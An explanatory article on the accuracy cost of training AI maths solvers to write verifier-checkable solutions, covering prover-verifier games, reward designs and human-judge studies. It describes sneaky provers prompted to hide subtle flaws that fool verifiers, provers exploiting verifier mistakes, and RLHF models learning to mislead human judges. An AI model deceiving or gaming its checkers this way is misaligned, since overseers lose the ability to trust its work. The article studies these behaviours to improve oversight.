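# The accuracy cost of training AI solvers to produce solutions a verifier can check

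## What makes a solution checkable, and how its cost is measured

The legibility tax is the accuracy an AI system loses when developers train it to write solutions others can check, compared with the same system trained only to get answers right. These systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing and can write out solutions to mathematics problems. A model that produces a solution is called a solver. Whatever judges the solution is a verifier, which may be a person, a smaller model or a program that checks proofs. A solver that must also convince a verifier is usually called a prover.

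People want to use AI solvers for problems they could not solve themselves. They can catch mistakes if the answer comes with working they can follow and fault, but otherwise they must either trust the answer or discard it. Nearly all the measurements come from mathematics, because its problem sets include known right answers, called the ground truth, that a computer can compare with a solver's final answer.

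Checkability has two parts, completeness and soundness. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) defines completeness as the verifier accepting correct solutions from an honest solver, and soundness as the verifier rejecting incorrect solutions, including ones written to fool it. Both are necessary because a verifier could be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything, and still be useless. No person or neural network is perfect at either, so experiments settle for high acceptance of good solutions and low acceptance of bad ones.

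Kirchner and colleagues also require the honest solver to be right every time, so a wrong answer counts as a failure of completeness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop that requirement, reasoning that a model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others. Their definition is more convenient for measuring a legibility tax because it separates accuracy from checkability, so one can fall while the other rises.

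### How a solver learns from known answers

The usual way to make a solver more accurate is reinforcement learning. The solver writes several attempts at a problem, a reward function scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For problems with a known answer, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the solver's answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise. This is outcome supervision, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

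The method needs both successful and failed attempts at each problem. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, that if all the attempts succeed or all fail, they get the same score and the algorithm learns nothing from them. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

Before the final answer, the model writes a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that helps it reach the right answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that much later work has relied on. The paper reports that the accuracy of a model with 6 billion parameters dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer without any steps.

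The solver needs the text of a solution to reach the answer, and the verifier needs the same text to judge the answer. An outcome reward shapes the text only for the solver's purposes, so the steps can become repetitive, compressed or wrong, and the reward stays at 1 as long as the last line matches the reference answer. Cobbe and colleagues already noticed that some of their models' solutions reached the right number by flawed reasoning. The most natural explanation of why requiring readable steps might lower accuracy is that it constrains the text the solver reasons in.

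Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score solutions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's preferences between responses. Cobbe and colleagues instead trained a reward model on ground truth. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the model to predict the label. They called this model a verifier, and it is one in the sense above. Reward models can also score individual steps, as in process supervision.

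A developer can use such scores without changing the solver. In best-of-n, the solver writes n solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. With n at 100, the 6-billion-parameter solver of Cobbe and colleagues did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, which the researchers attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that fools the verifier. Drawing enough samples can therefore cause a failure of soundness even when no one is trying to deceive the verifier.

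### A hurried person, a weaker model, a proof checker

Verifiers differ in how strict they are, and a person with little time is among the least strict. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds per solution. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed three to ten minutes, on questions about texts and on programming tasks. After ordinary RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the judges. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers went up by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The reward favoured answers that seemed right to people, which was easier to improve than correctness, so the models learned to mislead without anyone training them to. Any figure for human legibility also depends on the time limit, since judges would presumably catch more errors if they had longer.

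A weaker model is cheaper and can judge thousands of solutions during a training run, which people cannot. The hope is that if a small model can follow a large model's solution, a person can too. Whether the small model is stricter than a hurried person depends on how its developers trained it. Cobbe and colleagues found that verification stayed effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the solver. They took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on coarse heuristics rather than a thorough check.

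Another way to evaluate a solution with a weak model is to test whether the model can finish it from its opening part. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut each chain at successive points, gave the opening part to one of two small models, and recorded whether the small model reached the right answer. Their main score is the average success rate over all the cuts.

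More accurate models tended to get lower transfer scores, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh. The pattern is loose, though, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, joint third in accuracy, came first and third on the transfer score. The correlation also can't show how much accuracy is lost by training for readability, because the models come from different companies with different data and training, and no two differ only in whether they were trained to be readable. In addition, the transfer score measures how helpful the text is, which is related to how easily a verifier can spot an error in it but not the same. Roytburg and colleagues did find that the score partly predicted how well weak models could verify mathematical and logical solutions, and less so where the solutions depended on facts.

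The strictest verifier is a proof-checking program such as Lean, a language in which people and models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, and fluent prose cannot help a proof pass. The program cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the whole argument. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the meaning of the statement as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof. It also puts AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, and describes extra checks for them.

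### The alignment tax and its price in compute

The idea of a tax comes from AI safety, where "alignment" means making a system do what people intend. The community site LessWrong defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of building an aligned system over an unaligned one. In the best case it describes, there is no tax, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance and the system is not worth having.

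Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost into three while he was working at OpenAI:

- A performance tax is a loss of capability. If the unaligned model has performance Z on some task and the aligned model has a lower performance Z′, the aligned model pays a performance tax on that task.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment: researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5–20% of what GPT-3, the model underneath it, had cost to develop.
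- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay in calendar time. For GPT-3 the whole alignment process took about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three.

The performance tax can be negative. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, and that OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size.

The tolerable tax depends on the use. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. He thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for a system doing alignment research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

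The legibility tax is a loss of performance. Kirchner and colleagues gave it this name, citing Leike, when their checkable solver was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. Training against a verifier also takes more development work and time, since somebody has to build and train the verifier, but an accuracy table doesn't include these.

Accuracy differences are hard to compare across tests, so Leike proposed converting them into compute. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference time to get back from Z′ to Z, the tax is T%. For example, if best-of-2 on every task is enough, the model writes one extra solution per task and the tax is 100%.

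His second example has a small inconsistency. If the model needs best-of-4 on only a tenth of tasks, he multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%. But the model would have written one of those four solutions anyway. On 100 tasks it now writes 130 solutions where it used to write 100, so the extra computing is 30%. Counting only the extra samples agrees with his definition and with his first example, and conversions from here on follow that convention. (It also leaves out the cost of running the scorer, which is small if the scorer is a small model.)

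The conversion assumes that more samples can recover the lost accuracy. This requires a solver that is right at least occasionally and a scorer good enough to pick out a correct solution from the samples.

### Two solvers and a hundred problems

An invented example shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Two solvers attempt the same 100 problems, and the same imperfect checker accepts or rejects each solution.

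| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers the checker accepts | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 8 | 2 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 14% | 3% |

A has much higher final-answer accuracy, and B's legibility tax is 20 points. But if the user acts only on answers that pass the check, A supplies 56 answers, of which 8 are wrong, and B supplies 59, of which 2 are wrong. B gives this user more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice however bad an error is.

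The checker rejects 44 of A's solutions, and 32 of those are right. A's answers are right 86% of the time when the checker accepts them and 73% of the time when it rejects them, so the verdict gives little information about whether an answer from A is right. For B, the figures are 97% and 7%.

A perfect verifier would reverse the ranking again, passing 80 answers from A and 60 from B. A user who doesn't check at all and cares only about the number of right answers would also rank A higher. Usable accuracy therefore depends on both the solver and the verifier.

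B's tax can also be measured in computing, at least in principle. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success and the scorer were perfect, best-of-2 would bring B to 84 right answers, past A's 80, so B would need at most 100% more computing to match A. Real solvers tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the true figure would be higher. If B has no chance at all on the 40 problems it missed, it can't match A however many samples it takes.

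Three things need asking of any experiment that claims to have measured this tax, or to have found none.

The accuracy cost has to be measured against a model trained hard for correctness, because a checkable solver can be less accurate than that model and still be more accurate than the model it started from. The two trained models should also have had the same starting point and a similar amount of training.

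A study can show how training for checkability affects a solver's accuracy only if it trains the solver, rather than just selecting from its outputs. Best-of-n selection with a better scorer can raise a system's score without changing the solver, so that result is useful evidence about the scorer.

Whether a solution is checkable depends on the verifier. A solution that a small model reliably accepts may still be too hard for a person to check in 45 seconds, and a proof that Lean accepts may be close to unreadable for both the model and the person.

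## How the prover-verifier game trains a solver to be checkable

A solver trained only on final answers gets no reward for writing clearly, and a verifier trained on that solver's ordinary solutions has not been trained on wrong solutions written to fool it. The prover-verifier game addresses both problems by training the two models against each other.

The prover-verifier game is based on interactive proofs from the theory of computation. An interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a trusted verifier with little computing power. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neural networks in both roles to test whether they could learn a reliable way to prove things.

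### Why the verifier has to commit first

The game deals with yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends a message arguing for "yes", even when the correct answer is no. The verifier reads the message and answers the question, and its training rewards it for being right. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no, so the message helps the verifier only as far as the verifier can check it.

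One task shows what a good outcome looks like. Each image is a small grid containing one plus sign, red or blue, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it needs to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

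Whether the game ends up there depends on which player commits first, fixing its strategy while the other adapts. A smaller example from the same paper shows why. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier can't see the input and has to guess it from the prover's message, while the prover's goal is always to get the verifier to guess 1. The prover can either report the input truthfully or send a blank message every time.

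If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by communicating nothing. If it reports truthfully, the verifier learns to rely on its reports and answers 0 whenever the input is 0, which gives the prover an infinite loss under the paper's scoring rule. If it always sends a blank, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a 50% chance, and the prover's loss is only 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people give up on finding out what is true.

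If the verifier commits first to the rule "answer 1 only if the message is 1", truthful reporting becomes the prover's best reply. When the input is 0, no message the prover can send gets a 1. When the input is 1, the truthful message gets a 1 but a blank message doesn't.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the stable outcome of a game in which a leader picks its strategy knowing that a follower will reply as well as it can. Neither side can then gain by changing. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose at the same time and neither can gain by changing alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the prover-verifier game, which differ in who moves first and in when the players see the question. If the verifier sees the question and its true answer before choosing a strategy, it can output that answer every time and learn nothing about checking. If both choose at once, a complete and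 sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits before it sees the question and before the prover commits.

Computing a leader-follower equilibrium for neural networks often takes too much computation, so the experiments alternated ordinary training updates between the two players. The verifier's accuracy during training was a poor test of the result, because a verifier can score well without checking anything if it notices a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the true answer. The experiments therefore tested a frozen verifier, first by training the prover further against it and then by optimising the messages directly to get a "yes".

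On the plus-sign task, the game-trained verifier's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were true) was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated could not resist either attack. These figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, because the verifier's performance kept fluctuating during training. They show that a sound protocol can emerge on a toy problem, but are weaker evidence of how reliably one does.

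### A learned verifier or a fixed one

The verifier doesn't have to be a trained model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to convince a checking algorithm that people write by hand and prove sound in advance. Soundness means that the algorithm accepts a false answer with probability at most s, whatever the prover, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the algorithm. The model's "verifiability", β, is the average probability, over a given distribution of inputs, that the algorithm accepts its answer. The model must therefore be right at least β − s of the time on that distribution.

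The test case was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. A proof consists of two more whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6, and the coefficients −1 and 1 work because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Dividing 12 and 18 by 6 confirms that 6 is a common divisor. A wrong answer fails at least one of these two checks, whatever coefficients are given.

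A small model trained only to give the answer was right 99.8% of the time. When its training examples also included proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded it when the algorithm accepted its proof raised the proved share to 78.3%. Including the intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best, giving 96.0% proved and 98.6% right. That is 1.2 points less accurate than the answer-only model, or about a dozen more wrong answers on a test of 1,000 pairs. The loss is small, but the task is very easy, and the model had to learn a second, harder skill with the same number of parameters.

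The guarantee is strong, but somebody has to write a checking algorithm for each kind of question, and Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) say this reliance on hand-crafted verifiers distinguishes such work from their own. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the fixed algorithm checks each answer when the model gives it, while prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training. Nobody knows how to write a sound algorithm that reads a schoolchild's word problem and judges a solution in English. A learned verifier can attempt this, though nobody can prove that it is sound.

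### The game for mathematical solutions

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a learned verifier that judges the prover's solution instead of answering the question itself. Their prover has to choose an answer from any number of possibilities and argue for it.

Write x for a problem and z for a solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in z matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. A prover π is checkable by the verifier v if two conditions hold:

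- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly than Amit and colleagues do, covering only provers from the same family. They wanted to know whether one system can rely on answers from another of a certain size, architecture and training, so their verifier only has to withstand the kind of model that will supply them.

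One prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, written h, its task is to give right solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, s, its task is to give wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier's utility is

−½ × the average over x of [ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) + l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ],

where l is a loss that equals 0 when the score matches the truth and is positive otherwise. The verifier does best when it gives 1 to every right solution it sees and 0 to every wrong one, whichever role produced it. The prover's utility is

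½ × the average over x of [ r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) + r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x))) ].

The second input to r is 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. The reward r must always be higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't, however convincing the one that doesn't fit is. Among solutions that fit, r must increase with the verifier's score.

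Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the provers can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover meet the definitions of completeness and soundness exactly when they are part of an equilibrium of this game in which the verifier moves first.

One half of the proof shows that if a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound, the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing its strategy. The helpful prover already gets the highest reward available, because it solves every problem correctly and the verifier fully accepts its solutions. The verifier scores every wrong solution 0, so the sneaky prover can do no better than a wrong solution that is rejected, and a right one would earn it less. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it can't improve either.

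The other half of the argument starts from an equilibrium. The verifier's loss there must be zero, because the verifier moved first and could have picked a rule with zero loss. The helpful prover solves every problem correctly, since otherwise it could earn more by switching to a right solution. Its solutions must also all score 1, or the verifier's loss would be above zero, and this establishes completeness. Soundness holds because if any wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would submit it, or a wrong one that scored higher, and the verifier's loss would again be above zero.

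Kirchner and colleagues assume, without justifying it, that the verifier could have picked a rule with zero loss, and much of their argument depends on this. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem for their own version of the game, justify the assumption by saying that a perfect classifier exists. Taken literally, that is a very strong assumption, because a verifier that could judge every possible solution correctly could find the right answer by trying candidates and wouldn't need to read the solver's working.

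However, the proof only requires that the verifier can pick some rule that is complete and sound, which is what Anil and colleagues assumed for their game. Such a rule may reject many correct solutions as long as, for each problem, it accepts one that the prover can write. For example, it might accept only solutions that spell out every step in a form a weak model can follow. The prover then has to write in that form, which is the purpose of the game. The theorem doesn't establish that a small language model can learn such a rule for word problems, so that has to be tested by experiment.

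Real language models break the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- They choose words at random from a probability distribution, and they can represent only some of the possible rules for turning problems into solutions. A wrong solution that would fool the verifier may exist without the sneaky prover ever finding it.
- Nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues aim for an approximate, local one.
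- The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions, so training one role also changes the other, whereas in the theorem each can change alone. The researchers suspect this is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues ask only that the verifier stand up to a limited set of attacks.

Training is also limited to problems with known answers, because both utilities contain c(x, z). For problems nobody can solve, the hope is that a model trained to write checkable solutions to other problems will keep doing so. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

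### One round of training

The prover and the verifier are both models from the GPT-4 family, with the verifier usually much smaller. Before the game starts, the researchers train both lightly on mathematical text that includes human-written proofs and derivations. They combine the GSM8K word problems with 100,000 synthetic ones generated with ChatGPT and split the collection into equal halves, one for each model, so the verifier never trains on a problem that the prover has practised on.

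A round has four steps.

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In round 0 these all come from the untrained prover. In later rounds the provers from earlier rounds supply part of the mixture, each in an equal share, and the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Each share contains as many right solutions as wrong ones.
2. They train a verifier on this mixture to score right solutions above wrong ones.
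3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover on the other half of the problems by reinforcement learning, giving it the helpful or the sneaky role at random each time. The reward combines the verifier's score with whether the answer fits the role. A small penalty discourages the prover from drifting far from its starting point.
4. They keep the new prover as a source of solutions for later verifiers, and begin the next round with both players back at their initial weights.

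Only the mixture of solutions changes from one round to the next. Old solutions stay in it, so each new verifier must handle the tricks from every round so far.

The training loop approximates the theory's order of play by keeping the verifier fixed while the prover learns its best reply. The match is imperfect because a true leader would anticipate that reply before committing, whereas this verifier is trained on it only in the next round.

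The verifier is trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. The loss for each pair is −log σ(V − V′), where V is the right solution's score, V′ is the wrong one's, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the right solution scores 1 and the wrong one 0, the loss is about 0.31; if the scores are swapped, it is about 1.31. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this loss, so a second term pulls all scores towards zero. The scores can be any number, unlike the 0-to-1 score in the theorem. In early trials, training the verifier to classify single solutions instead made no real difference to how the game went.

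The researchers instruct both roles to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky role's prompt has an extra paragraph, headed as a dishonest mode, which presents the exercise as a study aid. It tells the model to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. In the main run, the researchers ended each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

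### Three ways to reward the prover

The theorem leaves open exactly how to combine the verifier's score with the fit to the role. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards.

The signed relative reward uses a solution's relative score, which is its verifier score minus the average score of its batch. A batch is the set of solutions the prover has just written for one problem in one role. A solution that scores above the average receives its relative score if it fits the role and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Any solution at or below the average receives −1, whether or not it is correct.

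The correctness-gated reward is the verifier's score if the solution fits the role, and a flat penalty of −2 if it doesn't.

The raw score ignores correctness and roles, and pays whatever the verifier gives.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 0.5, 0 and −2.5. The average is 0, so each solution's relative score equals its original score.

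| Solution (invented) | Verifier's score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −2.5 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |

All three rewards are highest for the correct, convincing solution, but they rank the middle two solutions differently. The correctness-gated reward is much higher for the unconvincing correct solution than for the fairly convincing wrong one, as the theorem requires. The signed relative reward reverses that order, with −1 for the correct solution and −0.5 for the wrong one, and so does the raw score, with 0 and 0.5.

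Reinforcement learning roughly makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. The average correctness-gated reward in this batch is −0.5, so the correct but unconvincing solution, at 0, would become more likely. The average signed relative reward is about −0.1, so the same solution, at −1, would become less likely, and training would push against it harder than against the wrong solution at −0.5.

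The signed relative reward could make a checkable solver less accurate. On a hard problem, the prover may be able to reach the right answer only through a messy solution that the verifier scores poorly, and the reward would train it away from such solutions. The reversal affects only mildly convincing wrong solutions, because a wrong solution more than 1 point above the average earns less than −1. No experiment has shown that this effect reduces accuracy in practice. Kirchner and colleagues instead point to the constraint on the text the prover reasons in as the source of the lost accuracy. They proposed using a second model to rewrite finished solutions, and Kim and Lee later built one.

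They knew that the flat −1 departs from the theorem's conditions, but they kept it because it prioritizes being convincing over fitting the role and because training converged better with it.

The third option uses the raw score and gives the prover no role. It is called iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The prover trains on the verifier's score until it has learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes and its accuracy falls below 20%. The next verifier then trains on right and wrong solutions from every stage of that decline. The prover generally took longer to find an exploit in later rounds, but a small pilot with human judges found no clear gain in legibility.

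### Why the correctness-gated reward trained worse

The correctness-gated reward trained worse, although it looks better in theory because it never scores a wrong solution above a correct one in the helpful role. If the game is working, the sneaky prover should need more training in each round to catch up with the helpful one, because the verifier is getting harder to fool. With this reward, the number of training steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise again only from round 5.

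The researchers think the two roles became too easy to tell apart. After round 0, most of the right solutions in the verifier's training mixture come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role. Balancing the numbers of right and wrong solutions doesn't change that. If the roles also write in different styles, the verifier can score well by recognising the style while learning little about mathematics. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of "tell".

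To test the idea, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They scored it by the probability that it would rank a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the signed relative reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the correctness-gated reward, the model could easily tell the roles apart in every round.

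The reward formulas may explain why. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover escapes the −2 penalty with almost any wrong solution, since even a clumsy one that scores −1 is an improvement. The prover therefore quickly learns to be wrong in whatever style is easiest, and only then learns to make its solutions convincing. This fits the training records, in which the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped fast and its scores rose slowly. Under the signed relative reward, a clumsy wrong solution earns the same −1 as an unconvincing right one, so the sneaky prover gains nothing until its wrong solutions score above the average. This probably keeps them closer in style to the helpful ones.

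It is still a hypothesis that separable roles caused the poor progress, since the evidence shows only that the two occurred together. Kirchner and colleagues also say that they may not have tuned the correctness-gated version well, or that it may have needed more rounds. They had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the signed relative reward and reused that setting for the correctness-gated version.

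### How much smaller the verifier should be

The researchers measured a verifier's size by the computing power used in its initial training, as a fraction of the prover's. Training in the game went much the same way for verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size, although the larger ones were harder to fool.

With the verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable, and the provers were inaccurate as well as hard to read. In one problem from this run, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asks for the father's age, which is 45. The prover's solution begins with many sentences promising to introduce useful concepts and notations, then turns the ages into dollars and answers 385. The researchers suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all, in which case its scores can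 reward only mannerisms.

A verifier equal in size to the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the provers trained against it were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The verifier may also have been capable enough to follow a tangled solution, or to solve a grade-school problem on its own, so that its scores didn't push the prover to write plainly. The lack of that pressure would explain why the provers stayed accurate.

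Neither failure is conclusive. The researchers tuned the mixture of solutions at 1/1,000 and reused it at the other sizes, and they say they can't rule out poor settings as the cause of the trouble at both extremes. The human judgements of the equal-sized case also come from the early pilot, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their scores.

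## What OpenAI's grade-school maths experiment cost and gained

Kirchner and colleagues compared three solvers: a starting model lightly trained on human-written mathematics, a copy trained by reinforcement learning only to get right answers, and another copy trained in the prover-verifier game. The correctness-only solver was the most accurate, and people found its solutions the hardest to judge. The starting model was the least accurate, but its solutions were easy to judge. The game-trained solver's solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and its accuracy was between those of the other two.

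### Half the gain in accuracy

The paper shows these accuracies as points on charts, so the percentages quoted here could be off by a few points. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that training with the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the accuracies at 60% for the game-trained solver and 80% for the correctness-only one, apparently from reading a chart. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

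On this reading, the legibility tax is 20 points out of a possible gain of 40. The game-trained solver gets 40 problems in 100 wrong, twice as many as the correctness-only solver. The gap narrowed during the game because the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round. It is unclear whether more rounds would have narrowed it further.

### What happened to the text

The correctness-only reward did not discourage extra working, and the solver's solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length the researchers allowed. Solving a problem twice may well help a model catch its own mistakes, which would explain why training favoured it, but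 a reader with little time has to read all of it.

The game changed the text in a different direction. OpenAI illustrates this with a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model's two-line solution gives Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and multiplies by 5 to get 45. The answer is right, but squaring works only because Aliya is 3. If she were 4, the same step would give 16 instead of 12. A reader has to notice that the square stands in for "three times as old".

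After one round of the game, the solution gives each person's age a sentence or two and introduces the facts with "From the problem description". By round 5, most of the padding is gone. For each person, the solution restates one relationship and does one multiplication. A reader can check each line against the problem without working out what the solver had in mind. OpenAI picked these examples, so they show the style but not how common it was.

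### The study with human judges

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues showed 75 paid judges solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only solver after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each test problem, they took up to one right and one wrong solution from each solver. Each judge saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50%.

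Judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each whole solution was valid, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. The researchers asked them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. In one sample task, a pink frog weighs the same as a green toad, but the solution describes the frog as a green toad. The solution then correctly adds the weights of five animals and their container to get 260 pounds, so a judge following the instructions should accept it.

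The researchers paid judges for finishing tasks and never told them whether their verdicts were right. No judge worked more than four hours, which limited both practice and fatigue. The study collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per judge. The researchers left out four judges who did no better than chance. They also left out every problem whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round.

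Judges could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them. They were slower and less accurate on the correctness-only solver's solutions, and accuracy dropped most on problems that the solver could not reliably solve. OpenAI reports that judges made "nearly twice as many errors" on these highly optimised solutions as on "less optimized solutions". The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, describes this as a comparison with the game-trained solver, which may also be roughly true but isn't the comparison OpenAI made.

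Judges became more accurate and faster with the game-trained solver from one round to the next, and by the end they did as well as they had with the starting model. The game therefore preserved legibility while the solver's accuracy rose, but nothing in the study suggests that it made solutions easier to judge than they were at the start. The improvement claimed in the paper's title is relative to earlier rounds and to correctness-only training.

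The study left out some problems, including those a solver always gets right. Its solutions to these problems are probably the easiest to judge, and the correctness-only solver should have more such problems. The error figures may therefore overstate that solver's disadvantage over the whole test set.

### Whether the judges end up with better answers

Twice as many errors in judging sounds decisive, but the correctness-only solver also produces about half as many wrong solutions for a judge to miss. A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that judges err on 15% of the game-trained solver's solutions and on 30% of the correctness-only solver's, and that they err equally often on right and wrong ones. These two rates are invented to fit the published description. For 100 problems they give:

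| | Game-trained solver | Correctness-only solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 80 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 51 | 56 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 6 | 6 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 9 | 24 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 34 | 14 |

Someone who uses only accepted answers does slightly better with the correctness-only solver, which gives 5 more right answers and no more wrong ones. The game-trained solver is better for someone who plans to redo the rejected problems by hand, because about four in five of its rejected solutions are wrong. Most of the correctness-only solver's rejected solutions are right, so most of the work of redoing them would be wasted.

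The result depends on the assumptions. With error rates of 20% and 40%, which fit the description equally well, each solver would have 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones accepted. The correctness-only solver gets more wrong answers accepted if judges tend to accept solutions they can't follow, and fewer if they tend to reject them. The table also assumes that wrong solutions are honest mistakes. A solver trying to get wrong answers accepted would be a much harder test, and the main study did not include one.

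### Solutions written to deceive

The evidence on how well people spot sneaky solutions comes from the early pilot. Its ten judges had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order. They correctly labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell over the rounds.

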